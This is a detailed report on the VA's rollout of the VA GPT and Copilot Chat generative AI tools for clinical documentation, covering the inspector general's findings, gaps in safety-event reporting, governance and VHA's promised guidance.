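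Three weeks later, the veteran goes to another VA clinic with a sinus infection. The nurse practitioner checks the allergy list and the latest note, finds no drug allergy and prescribes amoxicillin. The veteran assumes that VA knows about her reaction and doesn't recognize the drug's name. An hour after the first dose, her throat begins to swell. She recovers after emergency treatment and a night in the hospital.

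An emergency room nurse files a report that the patient received amoxicillin despite an earlier reaction and that the chart listed no allergy. The doctor's note looks like any other, so the nurse does not know that AI played a part and does not mention it.

The patient safety manager files the event as a medication error, which it was. The form has no AI category, and the manager would have had no reason to choose one. A pharmacist reviews the case. *Use of the Joint Patient Safety Reporting System for Patient Safety* (Sahay, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports that VA pharmacists review medication errors. The pharmacist adds the allergy to the record and reminds the second clinic to ask patients about past reactions. The manager thanks the nurse and closes the report on the ninth day.

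Everyone has handled the report properly, and the reminder may prevent other mistakes. But the reminder went to the clinic that prescribed the drug, while the doctor who signed the faulty note doesn't hear about the error and keeps using the same prompt. In the regional statistics, the case is counted as a medication error.

A root cause analysis would have a better chance of discovering the AI's role. The team would ask why the allergy was missing from the note, and the doctor might remember how he wrote it. But doctors also forget to record allergies when they write notes themselves, so the team would already have a plausible explanation. The note has no label that would prompt anyone to ask about Copilot Chat. If the team instead reviewed the case together with dozens of other medication errors, it might never speak to the doctor.

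The AI lead at the National Center for Patient Safety similarly told the VA Office of Inspector General that a manager may choose a category based on what happened to the patient and not identify the part a generative AI tool played. The AI lead called the problem "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

### What it means that the search found nothing

The reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year, according to the center's AI lead. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the system for any mention of AI and found none, but did not give the search terms or the years the search covered.

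The result would be odd even if AI had never harmed a VA patient, because VA counted 138 AI uses in operation in 2025, and someone filing a report could have mentioned one that caught a human error. Either staff hardly ever write about AI in these reports, or the search missed some of the terms they use for it, such as product names.

Simple arithmetic shows how little the result reveals about harm. Suppose that AI contributed to 200 of the events in the system, and that one reporter in 1,000 noted it. The expected number of mentions is then

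200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2.

If reporters act independently of each other, the chance of finding no mention at all is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The result depends heavily on how often reporters recognize AI's role:

| Reporters who note AI's role | Expected mentions among 200 events | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | Almost zero |

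How much the search rules out depends on how often reporters recognized AI's role in an event. If one in ten did, even 30 AI-related events would probably have produced at least one mention. If only one in 1,000 did, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no mention after 3,000 events. Nobody has measured this rate at VA, so the search result is compatible with no AI-related events and with hundreds that almost nobody recognized.

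The share is probably low. In a survey of 124 people by ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, 31 percent had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35 percent were unsure. Most respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, so they should have been better than average at recognizing such errors. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and not specific to VA, but it is some evidence that such errors happen.

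People also cannot report an error they have missed. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at MedStar Health, described a simulation in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. Three-quarters of them missed an error in the draft, he said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

Many events never enter a reporting system, whether or not AI is involved. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals outside VA failed to capture half of the harm events that federal inspectors identified among Medicare patients, often because the hospitals defined harm narrowly. If VHA captured a similar share, 200 events in its system would mean about 400 had occurred in its hospitals and clinics.

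The closest comparison is Pennsylvania. Its Patient Safety Authority (2025), a state agency, searched a statewide database of reports for AI and found very few that described it as a cause or contributing factor. In most of the reports in its sample, AI had helped to prevent or detect a problem, such as by finding something on an X-ray that a person had missed. The database is larger than VHA's, with more than 300,000 reports in 2024.

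This is at least mild evidence that AI seldom causes harm. But the reports mostly involved AI whose role is easy to see, such as software that reads images or warns staff that a patient is about to leave the bed. Some involved note dictation, so at least some documentation errors do get reported. The Patient Safety Authority warned that the true number could be higher, because reporters may not know that a product uses AI or may not mention it. It asked staff to write "AI" and the software's name in their descriptions. VHA could make the same request without changing its form.

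### The request for an AI category

The National Center for Patient Safety had noticed the gap before the inspector general published the warning. According to its AI lead, the center asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the drop-down list of causes in 2025. The two organizations reached no formal decision.

After the January memo, the center planned to work with the agency on an AI category for a coming system update. It also wanted root cause analysis teams to recognize when AI had contributed to an event, and planned a campaign to encourage staff to report such events. On May 19, 2026, VHA replied to the VA Office of Inspector General that the center was leading efforts to update the reporting systems, and gave April 2027 as the target for the whole recommendation. The reply does not mention the Defense Health Agency or give a separate date for the category.

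As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the two agencies had released the update. They could have added the category without announcing it, since only their own staff use the form.

Sharing the system slows even small changes. But if military hospitals use the same category, VHA can learn from their errors too, and rare failures are easier to spot in a larger set of reports.

Other health systems have moved faster. By March 2026, MedStar staff could indicate in a safety report that AI might be involved, and Duke Health was introducing a similar option. Ratwani called MedStar's version "a weak solution" that would not catch much, because staff may blame something else for a problem AI caused. Duke is also bringing in clinicians who understand AI to help review the reports, and it has a separate inbox for AI problems that do not affect safety, according to Healthcare Innovation.

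An AI category would help with errors that staff recognize, such as a note that describes an examination the patient never had. It would not have changed the invented case, because neither the nurse nor the manager knew about the draft. If the form accepts only one cause, a manager also has to choose between "medication error" and "AI" when both are true. A separate question about whether AI was involved, with "unknown" as an answer, would avoid that and would show how often staff cannot tell.

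### What it would take to find AI errors

Labeling AI-written text would help most in the hypothetical case. If the doctor's note had been labeled, the pharmacist could have asked to see the transcript and found the missing reaction. VHA could also search for other notes by the same doctor, or compare allergy errors after AI-drafted notes with those after notes written without AI.

Busy clinicians will sometimes forget to add a label by hand. Some may leave it out on purpose, since VHA has told the VA Office of Inspector General that its planned guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. VA could add a button to VA GPT that sends the draft to the record with the label attached. Clinicians could still copy text by hand, or copy a sentence from a labeled note into a new, unlabeled one. VA would also have to decide whether a note still needs the label after a clinician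 has rewritten most of it.

Chat logs might help identify AI-drafted notes that are already in the record, which labels cannot do. If VA kept the text of each chat, it could compare the drafts with notes that the same user signed soon afterward and find many of the AI-drafted ones. According to *Teamwork and Patient Safety in Intensive Care Units*, VHA's Informatics Patient Safety office already examines logs when it receives reports of problems with the electronic health record, and tries to recreate what happened.

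Recreating a chat is harder, because the same prompt can produce a different draft the next time and the model may have changed since. Investigators would need the original input, prompt and output, as well as the model version. Storing these records would create a second collection of sensitive patient information for VA to protect. It would also let managers read what their staff type, which could push some clinicians toward tools that VA has not approved.

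VHA cannot determine AI's role in any of its 180,000 reported events, but reviewers in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) could assess it in each event because they knew exactly where AI was used. The study compared clinicians who saw an AI tool's warnings with clinicians for whom the tool ran silently. Over ten weeks, staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the group with AI and five in the group without it. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's suggestions had created a new risk, and three in the group without AI in which its hidden warnings might have prevented the lapse. Twelve reports are too few to show that the tool was safe, and it gave advice instead of writing notes.

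VHA also needs a shared definition of an AI safety event. The center and the AI offices, which had barely worked together before, plan to write one, but it could easily be too broad. One 2026 improvement activity in Medicare's payment program for clinicians is adding a field for AI events to a safety reporting system. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, the activity covers "any electronic tool" that supports clinical decisions, which would seem to include an ordinary dose calculator.

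Near misses are a particular problem because a clinician who deletes an invented finding from a draft has arguably prevented an error from reaching a patient. Suppose VHA clinicians drafted 1,000 notes a day with the chat tools and 31 percent contained an error, as in the audit by Fox and colleagues. If clinicians caught and reported every such note, they would file about 78,000 extra reports over 250 working days, and patient safety managers would have 43 percent more to read. But a definition limited to actual harm would discard the warnings that come before it. Rebecca Jones, data director of Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, said in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that about 96 percent of the state's reports involve no serious harm and that analysts there consider them extremely valuable.

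VHA could send errors that entered the signed record to the safety reporting system, and errors that clinicians caught in the draft to the team that runs the tool. A feedback button might be enough for reporting the draft errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyzed comments that users of one scribe had left after individual visits and found clear signs of potential safety problems, especially with medication and treatment.

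Even a good definition leaves some cases hard to classify. Jones asks whether it counts as an event when a clinician rejects an AI tool's recommendation as inappropriate for the patient. In the invented case, the draft left out the allergy, the doctor did not check it, and the nurse practitioner might have asked more questions. Recording AI as one contributing factor makes more sense than arguing over whether it was the cause.

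Finally, VHA would need to count how often clinicians use the tools for patient care. Without that count, it could not tell whether ten harmful omissions came from 1,000 notes, which would be alarming, or from a million, which might be a lower rate than doctors' own. *From model failure to system harm*, which proposes a standard set of facts for AI incident reports, notes that studies of AI products already in use lack reliable counts of this kind. With consistent labels, VHA could get most of what it needs by counting the labeled notes.

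Without such a count, VHA could also misread the effect of its improvements. Once the form has an AI category and staff know about it, the number of reports should rise from zero. Jones cautions that an increase in reports often means people are recognizing more events, not that more are happening. A rise in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that the chat tools had become more dangerous.

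Better searches could help in the meantime. Jones told the Betsy Lehman Center that large language models could find relevant reports that a keyword search misses, because they can recognize a concept in different wording. A model could find a report in which someone blamed "the auto-generated summary" without using the term AI. It could not identify AI involvement from the nurse's report about amoxicillin, because nothing in that report suggests it. At most, it could pick out events in which a note lacked something the patient had said or contained something that never happened. Someone would then have to ask each note's author how it was written.

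Research on detecting AI errors in health care is at an early stage. Mui, Sittig and Labkoff (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a structured review of errors and near misses involving clinical AI, modeled on the conferences where doctors discuss cases that went wrong. Their method starts once someone knows that AI was involved, and they leave evaluating how well it detects such events to future work.

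## Which offices were responsible and why they put access first

No single office was in charge of how clinicians used VA GPT and Copilot Chat. Two small AI teams promoted the tools and taught staff to use them, while the VHA office that studies medical errors had no part in introducing them. VA's leaders wanted employees to have AI quickly. Federal policy encouraged fast adoption but did not require VA to leave that office out.

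### Who did what in 2025

The National AI Institute was part of VHA's Digital Health Office. The Department of Veterans Affairs founded it under Secretary Robert Wilkie to set priorities for AI research and development rather than to regulate. By 2025 it was a small team with no permanent head. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) listed Gil Alterovitz as the institute's director for a February 2024 hearing, but Evan Carey was only acting director when he testified in September 2025.

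The Chief AI Officer team worked in the central Office of Information and Technology, outside VHA. Its head, Charles Worthington, was also VA's chief technology officer. The team kept the inventory of AI uses, sorted them into categories and held weekly office hours for people running AI projects.

The National Center for Patient Safety's own AI lead told the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) that patient safety should be involved "even for awareness". The AI lead recalled only one meeting with the Digital Health Office about AI and said other attempts to connect had not led to a joint work group. The OIG does not give the Digital Health Office's side, so it is unclear why these attempts failed.

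VHA's program offices and hospitals had the most freedom. They could develop or buy AI without formal approval, and consulting the two AI teams was optional. In its October 2025 strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs called the two teams "hubs" and the AI experts elsewhere in the organization "spokes". The department wanted hospitals to register their AI pilots centrally, which is different from seeking approval, and to report the results.

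The main decisions about a chat tool therefore belonged to different people:

| Decision | Who could make it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Let the tool handle veterans' data | VA, after a security and privacy review |
| Classify a use as high-impact, which would require testing and monitoring | The Chief AI Officer team, which categorized AI uses |
| Advise clinicians on prompts | Both AI teams |
| Start a separate AI project | Program offices and hospitals |
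| Look for patterns in reported errors | The National Center for Patient Safety, if the reports mentioned AI |

The security review was the one check that every tool had to pass. At a House hearing on September 15, 2025, Worthington said VA had no separate rules for AI, which needs the same security approval, called an "authority to operate," as any other system before it can receive veterans' data (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The review protects veterans from data theft, but a tool can pass it and still leave a drug allergy out of a note.

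VA had a body that could have brought some of these offices together, the AI Governance Council, which it chartered in 2024 as federal policy then required. The council was supposed to meet every two months, but a week after the change of administration in January 2025, its next meeting had not been scheduled, according to emails in Worthington's *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders* (2025). VA released the emails under the Freedom of Information Act. In October, VA still planned to "formalize" cooperation between its offices through a council "or similar mechanism". The OIG does not mention the council in its account of who oversaw AI in health care.

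The split also made it harder to say who should fix the problem. The OIG addressed all three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VHA, although the Chief AI Officer team was in a different part of the department.

### How VA came to "go faster"

VA's preference for quick access predates the Trump administration, since the department was already piloting chatbots in 2024. On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a review of federal AI policies, whose stated goal was American dominance in AI. That evening, Worthington wrote to colleagues that he saw nothing VA should necessarily stop doing. In February, after the vice president gave a speech on AI, Worthington asked permission to write to the council because he wanted VA's AI staff to know "they should not slow down".

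The White House budget office issued its new AI policy, M-25-21, on April 3. The next day, Worthington summarized it as meaning that VA should "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". A week later he praised the policy for emphasizing action and results, "not studies and analysis". On April 22 he wrote that the message was to be aggressive, with "common sense safeguards" where VA used AI in its most sensitive areas, including health care.

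Worthington, VA's chief AI officer, had a reason to sound enthusiastic in some of these emails, because they went to senior officials whose approval he needed. But the last email shows that he did not read the policy as permission to skip safeguards in health care.

VA had, however, presented VA GPT as a tool for office work, and Worthington did so again in his written testimony for the September hearing. If it had been used only for office work, it would not have needed the safeguards he had in mind for health care.

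An exchange at the same hearing suggested that clinicians were using AI for more than this. Subcommittee chairman Tom Barrett asked whether a doctor could describe a veteran's condition to a large language model and ask which risks to look for. Carey replied that VA had tools available that gave providers this kind of general advice. He did not name them, and nobody asked who had tested them.

The strategy that VA had online in October followed the same order of priorities. Of its five priorities, expanding employees' access to AI came first and governance, which VA called "nascent but growing", came last. VA wanted new products to get an initial authority to operate within 60 days, and it wanted practical experience to shape its standards instead of the other way around. It also planned to set up AI governance in its regional health networks, but only for high-impact uses. That plan would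 not have covered the chat tools, because VA did not classify them as high-impact.

In interviews, VA's leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) that they had put rapid access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The OIG does not name this person or list the rejected safeguards, so it is hard to judge whether the safeguards were impractical. The OIG accepted that the leader's view was consistent with the White House memorandum's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but pointed out that the memorandum also requires agencies to manage risk.

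Trade publications also linked the gap in oversight to the White House. U.S. Medicine wrote that VA's policy of minimizing barriers might be increasing the risk to veterans, and FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* makes a similar connection. Pressure from the White House helps explain VA's speed, but it explains less well why the chat tools had so few safeguards. Under the same policy, VA classified Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact and required testing and monitoring for it. FedScoop's headline also misplaces the blame, because the OIG criticized the leaders who had provided the tools without safeguards, not the clinicians who used them.

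### The case for quick access

The most common argument for AI at the hearing was that it could reduce paperwork. Barrett said health care providers complain most often that they spend too much time filling out forms and not enough with patients. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that VA was ready for AI but agreed that the technology could ease burnout. Worthington cited a survey in which 73 percent of users of VA's generative AI tool said it let them spend more time fully using their professional skills.

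The survey covered the whole workforce, so it does not show that VA GPT made clinicians less burned out. But if the tool saved a clinician two hours a week, holding it back for six months of testing would deprive that clinician of about 52 hours.

Worthington also argued that VA had little choice. "We cannot wait, because AI is here, whether we are ready or not," he told Representative Morgan Luttrell. He expected VA's suppliers to build AI into more of their products. He wanted to give every hospital the same standard tools, and cited VA GPT as an example. This is a good argument for a central chat tool, because VA can secure and study one tool more easily than a different one at every hospital.

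Another argument, which nobody made at the hearing, is that employees without an approved tool may turn to a public one. A doctor can open a chatbot on a phone and paste in a patient's history. VA would then lose control of the data and have even less chance of learning about errors. It is unclear how often this happens at VA, but the risk is a good reason to offer staff a secure alternative and to keep its safeguards light, since a tool that is too annoying to use will not keep staff away from public ones.

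Finally, the AI teams were very small. Worthington wrote in April 2025 that VA had "very few" AI experts, and the department's goal that October was a corps of at least ten. A team of that size could not approve every prompt a clinician might write. The clinician would also be a better judge of an individual note, having been at the visit.

### What users could not do alone

The clinician is the lowest reasonable level for checking a single note, but other parts of risk management do not work at that level. One doctor cannot tell whether colleagues elsewhere have found the same error, measure how often a prompt fails, or find out what Microsoft changed in an update. An office has to collect that information, and VA had not given any office the job.

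Relying on users also works against the goal of reducing their workload. Budzinski made this objection about the scribe, saying VA was placing "a massive burden on providers" by expecting them to introduce the tool to veterans, ensure its accuracy and report problems. The same objection applies to the chat tools, which came with less support. Clinicians who are short of time have the most to gain from a quick draft but are also the least likely to check it carefully.

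Worthington expected VA's health care system to help catch problems. He told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that it was "particularly well designed" for monitoring AI because monitoring is already part of its work. That plan would have been reasonable if the AI teams had worked with the National Center for Patient Safety, which nobody mentioned during the 85-minute hearing. At the time, the form for reporting errors had no category for AI.

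His written testimony was more reassuring than the OIG's later findings. He wrote that each AI use case "undergoes an AI Impact Assessment to identify and mitigate risks". VA GPT was in the inventory of use cases, but its classification exempted it from this assessment. VA may have assessed it as an office tool, but checking how well it drafts emails would do little to identify the risks of using it for visit notes.

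Carol Harris, who directs GAO's work on information technology and cybersecurity, warned the subcommittee about this kind of mismatch. Budzinski had asked what could go wrong if VA used a chatbot built for one program in another. Harris saw "significant risks" because the chatbot's training data would not be relevant to its new role. Her explanation fits a specialized chatbot better than a general-purpose tool like VA GPT. But her warning still applies in one respect, since evidence that a tool works for one purpose does not show that it works for another. VA's evidence for VA GPT was mostly surveys about time saved and job satisfaction.

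Harris also questioned whether VA could manage so many technology projects at once. It had no permanent chief information officer, which she called "hugely problematic", and did not fully know what skills its technology staff had. Its technology office had lost 931 staff and had requested almost $300 million less for fiscal year 2026 than the year before. Worthington replied that VA had the resources for high-impact AI but that it was "a tough environment".

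A shortage of staff can justify skipping a lengthy review, but some safeguards take little staff time. The AI teams could have invited the center's AI lead to their planning meetings, or asked the center to write a page on how to report an AI error. VA gave the center a seat on an AI subcommittee within months of the January memo, so doing this earlier would have been practical. The arguments for quick access are good reasons to provide the chat tools, but they do not explain why VA introduced them without involving the safety staff.

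### How VA's arrangement compares with outside guidance

On September 17, 2025, two days after the hearing, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published seven elements of responsible AI use in health care. The Joint Commission accredits VHA's hospitals, and the coalition brings together health care and technology organizations. The VA Office of Inspector General lists the elements but does not compare VA with them one by one. Its findings allow a rough comparison:

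| Element | VA's arrangements for clinical use of the chat tools |
|---|---|
| Formal AI governance | An informal collaboration between two teams |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Approval for patient data, but no labels on AI-drafted notes |
| Data security | A security review before use |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | None for the tools' output |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events | A general system that accepts anonymous reports, with no AI category |
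| Risk and bias assessments | Not required, because VA did not classify the tools as high-impact |
| Education and training | General training and tip sheets |

VA did best on privacy and security, where it could apply its existing software rules, and worst on monitoring quality, where it needed a process designed for AI. Judging VA against this guidance is a little unfair, because VA had introduced both tools before the guidance came out. The guidance is also not a federal regulation, and the OIG did not suggest that VHA's accreditation was at risk.

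The SAFER guides are eight federal guides on the safety of electronic health records. The 2025 edition, from the federal health department's office for health information technology, calls for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data" when organizations use generative AI. For VA, local data would mean its own visits and pat

ients' records rather than consultations with British actors. The guides also recommend putting AI experts, such as data scientists, on oversight committees. VA's AI experts were running the rollout, but its safety experts were not involved.

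VA's own bulletin from July 2023 is a fairer standard, because the department wrote it well before it gave the chat tools to all employees. The bulletin was not specific to health care, but it warned about veterans' safety and, according to the OIG, recommended "clear guidance and guardrails". The OIG cites a position paper for this recommendation, which Kimberly McManus and Varoon Mathur wrote for the chief technology officer's office in May 2023. By March 2025 McManus was VA's deputy chief AI officer, so the team that helped clinicians use the chat tools without such guardrails included someone who had recommended them two years earlier.

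## What VA agreed to do and what has happened since

VHA has agreed to write rules for clinical use of the chat tools and aims to finish them by April 2027. It accepted all three of the OIG's recommendations, although it agreed with the broadest one only "in principle". Since the January memo, it has included the National Center for Patient Safety in its discussions of AI. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the rules were finished, and VHA had not promised to restrict the tools in the meantime.

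### What the OIG asked for and what VHA promised

John Bartrum, then under secretary for health, signed VHA's reply on May 19, 2026, and the VA Office of Inspector General printed it in the June report. All three recommendations have the same target date.

| Subject | What the OIG asked the under secretary to do | VHA's answer | What VHA promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Review current use of the chat tools; define permitted clinical uses, oversight responsibilities and risk mitigation; outline a plan for implementation | Agreed in principle | Guidance on clinical use, controls to enforce it, and penalties for inappropriate use |
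| Safeguards | Evaluate whether safeguards for other high-impact tools, such as Ambient AI Scribe, should be adapted for clinical use of chat tools | Agreed | Guidance to ensure performance tests, impact assessments, monitoring, training and transparency |
| Monitoring | Oversee the integration of AI risk monitoring into patient safety programs; ensure staff are trained to identify and report AI-related events | Agreed | Educational resources, safety material for tool launches, and an updated reporting system |

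VHA does not explain why it agreed only "in principle" to the recommendation on permitted uses. Federal agencies generally use the phrase when they accept a recommendation's aim but want some freedom in how they carry it out. VHA may have used it because the OIG asked for a review of current use, which VHA's reply does not mention. A thorough review would be difficult because VA can't tell clinical chats from office work. It may also be because the under secretary has no authority over the Chief AI Officer team, which would have to take on some of the oversight, but both explanations are guesses.

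Without a review, VHA would have to decide which uses to allow without knowing what clinicians do with the tools. A survey of clinicians would be a cheap way to start.

VHA plans to set quality checks and staff responsibilities for "specified applications" of generative AI, which suggests different rules for different uses, in line with federal policy. If VHA follows through, the nurse practitioner in the invented blood pressure visit could look up whether she may use VA GPT for a visit note, and someone would have tested it for that purpose. Her colleague might see a label on the note, but only if VHA's "transparency mechanisms", which it does not define, include one.

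It also does not define "inappropriate use," which it plans to penalize. If VHA's rules are vague, a doctor who finds a serious error in a draft might keep quiet for fear of having broken them by using the tool. The doctor could file an anonymous report, but investigators would have trouble finding the prompt and transcript.

VHA also promised only to develop guidance by the target date of April 2027, and the OIG asked only for an outline of how VHA would implement that guidance. VHA could therefore meet the target before anyone has tested any prompts.

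### An evaluation instead of a new label

The recommendation on safeguards calls for an evaluation but not a high-impact label, so VHA could in theory comply by evaluating the safeguards and deciding against them.

In the opening summary of their June report, the inspectors describe the recommendation as "evaluating AI chat tools as high impact and requiring safeguards", and Nextgov/FCW described it in nearly the same way. The recommendation itself, however, requires no safeguards. Its phrase "other high-impact AI tools" implies that the inspectors also considered the chat tools high-impact, but they did not ask VA to adopt that view.

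The OIG uses similarly cautious wording elsewhere. In a report on holding mental health patients involuntarily, listed in VA OIG's public tracker, *Recommendations*, it asked the under secretary to determine whether certain guidelines should be required and to consider changing a directive. This wording leaves decisions about medical policy to VHA, but it also makes it easier for VHA to satisfy a recommendation without changing anything for patients.

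VHA offered more than the OIG had asked for. It promised not just to consider whether the safeguards were needed but to issue guidance ensuring that general-purpose tools undergo "appropriate initial and ongoing quality assurance activities" in clinical use. Four of these activities match practices that federal policy requires for high-impact AI: testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training. VHA does not mention an appeals process for patients or consultation with the public. It refers to staff responsibilities but does not say how much human oversight a drafted note needs.

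VHA's reply also leaves open whether VA will classify the tools as high-impact. If VA keeps them out of that category, the new safeguards will be VHA's own policy, which VHA could later relax by revising its guidance. VA would need a formal waiver to skip a required practice for a high-impact use, so the same tests and training would be harder to drop under that classification.

VHA's promise of "pre-deployment" assessments is also unclear, because its clinicians already use the tools. VHA could treat each clinical use as a new deployment and require a test before approving it. Or it could apply the requirement only to future products, in which case clinicians might keep using VA GPT for notes without a test. The first reading fits better with the promise to cover specified applications, but VHA does not commit to either.

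### Safety staff join the discussions

The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) made no recommendations in its January memo, so VHA had no formal obligation to act. VA's AI leaders still added a representative of the National Center for Patient Safety to VHA's AI Assessment Subcommittee. The OIG credits the memo with this change, which is plausible because the center's earlier approaches to the AI offices had achieved little.

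A second body, the AI in Healthcare Workgroup, will write the promised guidance. VHA's IT Committee announced the workgroup in January 2026, while the inspectors were still working, but the OIG does not say whether the memo played a part. The two teams that had promoted the chat tools, the National AI Institute and VA's Chief AI Office, lead the workgroup together and now have a formal way to cooperate.

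Under this arrangement, the people who know the tools best are in charge of the rules, but they must also set limits on a product whose success they have encouraged. The center has a seat on the subcommittee, which will help with the guidance but not lead the work. The OIG does not report whether the center also has a seat on the workgroup, or whether it could block a use it considered unsafe. VHA also plans to involve AI leaders from its regional networks.

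It is also unclear who will approve the final rules. The workgroup will report through the IT Committee to the under secretary, and the committee makes recommendations to several higher boards. The center will report on the safety reporting system through the subcommittee. This is a big improvement on an informal collaboration, but VHA still hasn't publicly named one person who can require clinicians to stop using a chat tool for a particular task.

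The most concrete result so far is safety information to accompany new generative AI tools. By May, the center had written it and the Chief AI Office had added it to the support materials for upcoming products. VHA does not say whether staff who already use VA GPT or Copilot Chat will get it too. They most need to know how to report an error, since they are already writing notes with the tools.

VHA's other educational plans only partly match the OIG's request. The OIG wanted staff trained to recognize and report AI-related safety events. In its reply, VHA describes resources for "incorporating patient safety processes into AI governance activities", which sounds like training for committees. The center's planned reporting campaign would come closer, but VHA gives no date for it apart from the overall target.

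### New leaders and a reorganization

Bartrum, who accepted the recommendations, left his post less than a month after the OIG published them. Marine Corps Times' *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* reports that he announced his resignation on June 30 and departed on July 6, after less than seven months in the job. He told staff that he looked forward to focusing on his family and health and to supporting the administration from the private sector. Nothing indicates that the OIG's report played any part in his decision.

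Reports of his replacement conflict. *VA Names Lee Payne Acting Under Secretary for Health* (Edwards, 2026), published July 8, identifies the new acting head as Lee Payne, the deputy under secretary. Two days later, an internal email identified John Figueroa as acting head, according to FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*. GovCon Wire noted the discrepancy and treated the email as more recent. Payne's appointment either lasted a few days or never took effect. Figueroa is the latest head of VHA identified in these reports, but they date from July.

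Figueroa had also been acting head from November 2025 to January 2026, so he led VHA during much of the inspectors' fieldwork for the memo. In his July email, he told staff that VHA would continue to adopt technologies such as the scribe and the new electronic health record. He also wanted a reorganization to help VHA "move faster and more efficiently". FedScoop does not report that he mentioned AI safeguards. The email gives no reason to expect a change in VA's preference for speed, though an introductory email is weak evidence of what a leader will do.

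Charles Worthington, the VA chief AI officer who had urged colleagues to "go faster", left in March 2026, and by September his former deputy, Kimberly McManus, was acting in the role. VA's central technology office, which includes her team, has also had trouble filling its top job. In April 2026 President Trump nominated Gary Shatswell, an adviser to VA Secretary Doug Collins, for the post. He was the White House's third candidate since January 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump nominates third VA CIO since the start of his administration* (2026).

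These changes in VHA's leadership need not delay the guidance, because the workgroup can write it no matter who is in charge. They matter more if the workgroup's members disagree. For example, the center might want clinicians to stop using the tools for summaries until someone has tested them, and the AI teams might object. A temporary leader may be reluctant to settle that dispute.

VHA was changing its management structure at the same time. Collins presented the plan to the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee on January 28, 13 days after the OIG published its memo (Collins, 2026, *Opportunities with VHA Reorganization*). On December 2, he called the reorganization complete and said it was being fine-tuned, according to the headline of Kime (2026), *VA healthcare reorganization complete, being ‘fine-tuned,’ Secretary Collins says*. The article describes the framework as in place and its implementation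 as still under way.

The reorganization could help if it clarifies who is responsible for AI in each region. It could also disrupt VHA's plan, which relies on AI leaders in the regional networks. The OIG acknowledged the reorganization in its June report and said it would monitor implementation, but did not predict how the changes would affect AI oversight.

### More AI tools before the rules

VA has continued to look for new chat tools while VHA works on its guidance. In late May, shortly after VHA replied to the OIG, VA asked AI companies about a new chat interface, partly for clinical work. In September, VA announced more general-use AI tools for its staff.

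A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but each new tool adds to the workgroup's task. A prompt that produces good notes in VA GPT may produce notes with more omissions in another product, so VHA would have to test each tool and train clinicians on how it tends to fail.

VHA promised to keep a list of the general-purpose tools its guidance covers and to update it as new ones become available, so the rules should still apply after VA GPT is gone. It did not promise to finish a tool's safety tests before clinicians get access to it, at least for the period before the guidance takes effect.

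VA could use its purchases to make the tests easier. For a new chat interface, it could reuse the scribe contract's terms on monitoring and notice of changes, and ask for a way to label text that clinicians copy into a record. VA would be in a stronger position if it asked for these functions before choosing a vendor, and it would not need to add them later.

### How the OIG can hold VHA to its plan

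The OIG cannot force VHA to meet the April target or adopt any particular safeguard. It states in the June report that its findings and recommendations do not define a standard of medical care or establish legal liability. A patient could not win a malpractice case just by showing that VHA had missed the target.

The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) can keep asking for evidence and publish the result. It lists each recommendation as open, closed and implemented, or closed and not implemented. On July 9, 2026, it listed all three AI recommendations as open. That was four weeks after publication and about nine months before the target date, so we can infer little about VHA's progress from that status. There is no public sign that the OIG has closed any of them since.

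The OIG says it will check that VHA's actions "have been effective and sustained". If it applies that standard strictly, VHA will need more than a finished document. It could show test results for approved uses, for example, or reports of AI errors that led to a better prompt. But the OIG might accept a written evaluation for the recommendation on safeguards, because that is all it asked for.

Delays would not be unusual, since more than a quarter of VA OIG's open recommendations across the department were over a year old in late November 2026. VA OIG counted 565 open recommendations and 859 that it had closed in the previous year. It listed 411 as open for less than a year, 148 for one to five years, and 15 for longer. These groups add up to 574, so at least one of the figures is slightly off. If VHA meets its target, the AI recommendations could close within a year of being issued.

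The OIG can close a recommendation that VA has not carried out. In an August letter, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, asked VA how it would resolve recommendations about its new electronic health record that the OIG had closed as "not implemented". He also asked for a timeline for those still open. The letter is not about AI, but it shows how Congress can press VA after the OIG has reached the limit of its powers.

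The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) sent the June report to the veterans' committees of both chambers of Congress, among others, but as of early December there was no public sign of a hearing or a bill on the chat tools in response. On its website, the OIG labels the June report as congressionally mandated, without naming the mandate, but labels the January memo from the same review as not mandated by Congress. One of the labels may be a mistake, and neither shows that lawmakers asked for an investigation of VA GPT or Copilot Chat.
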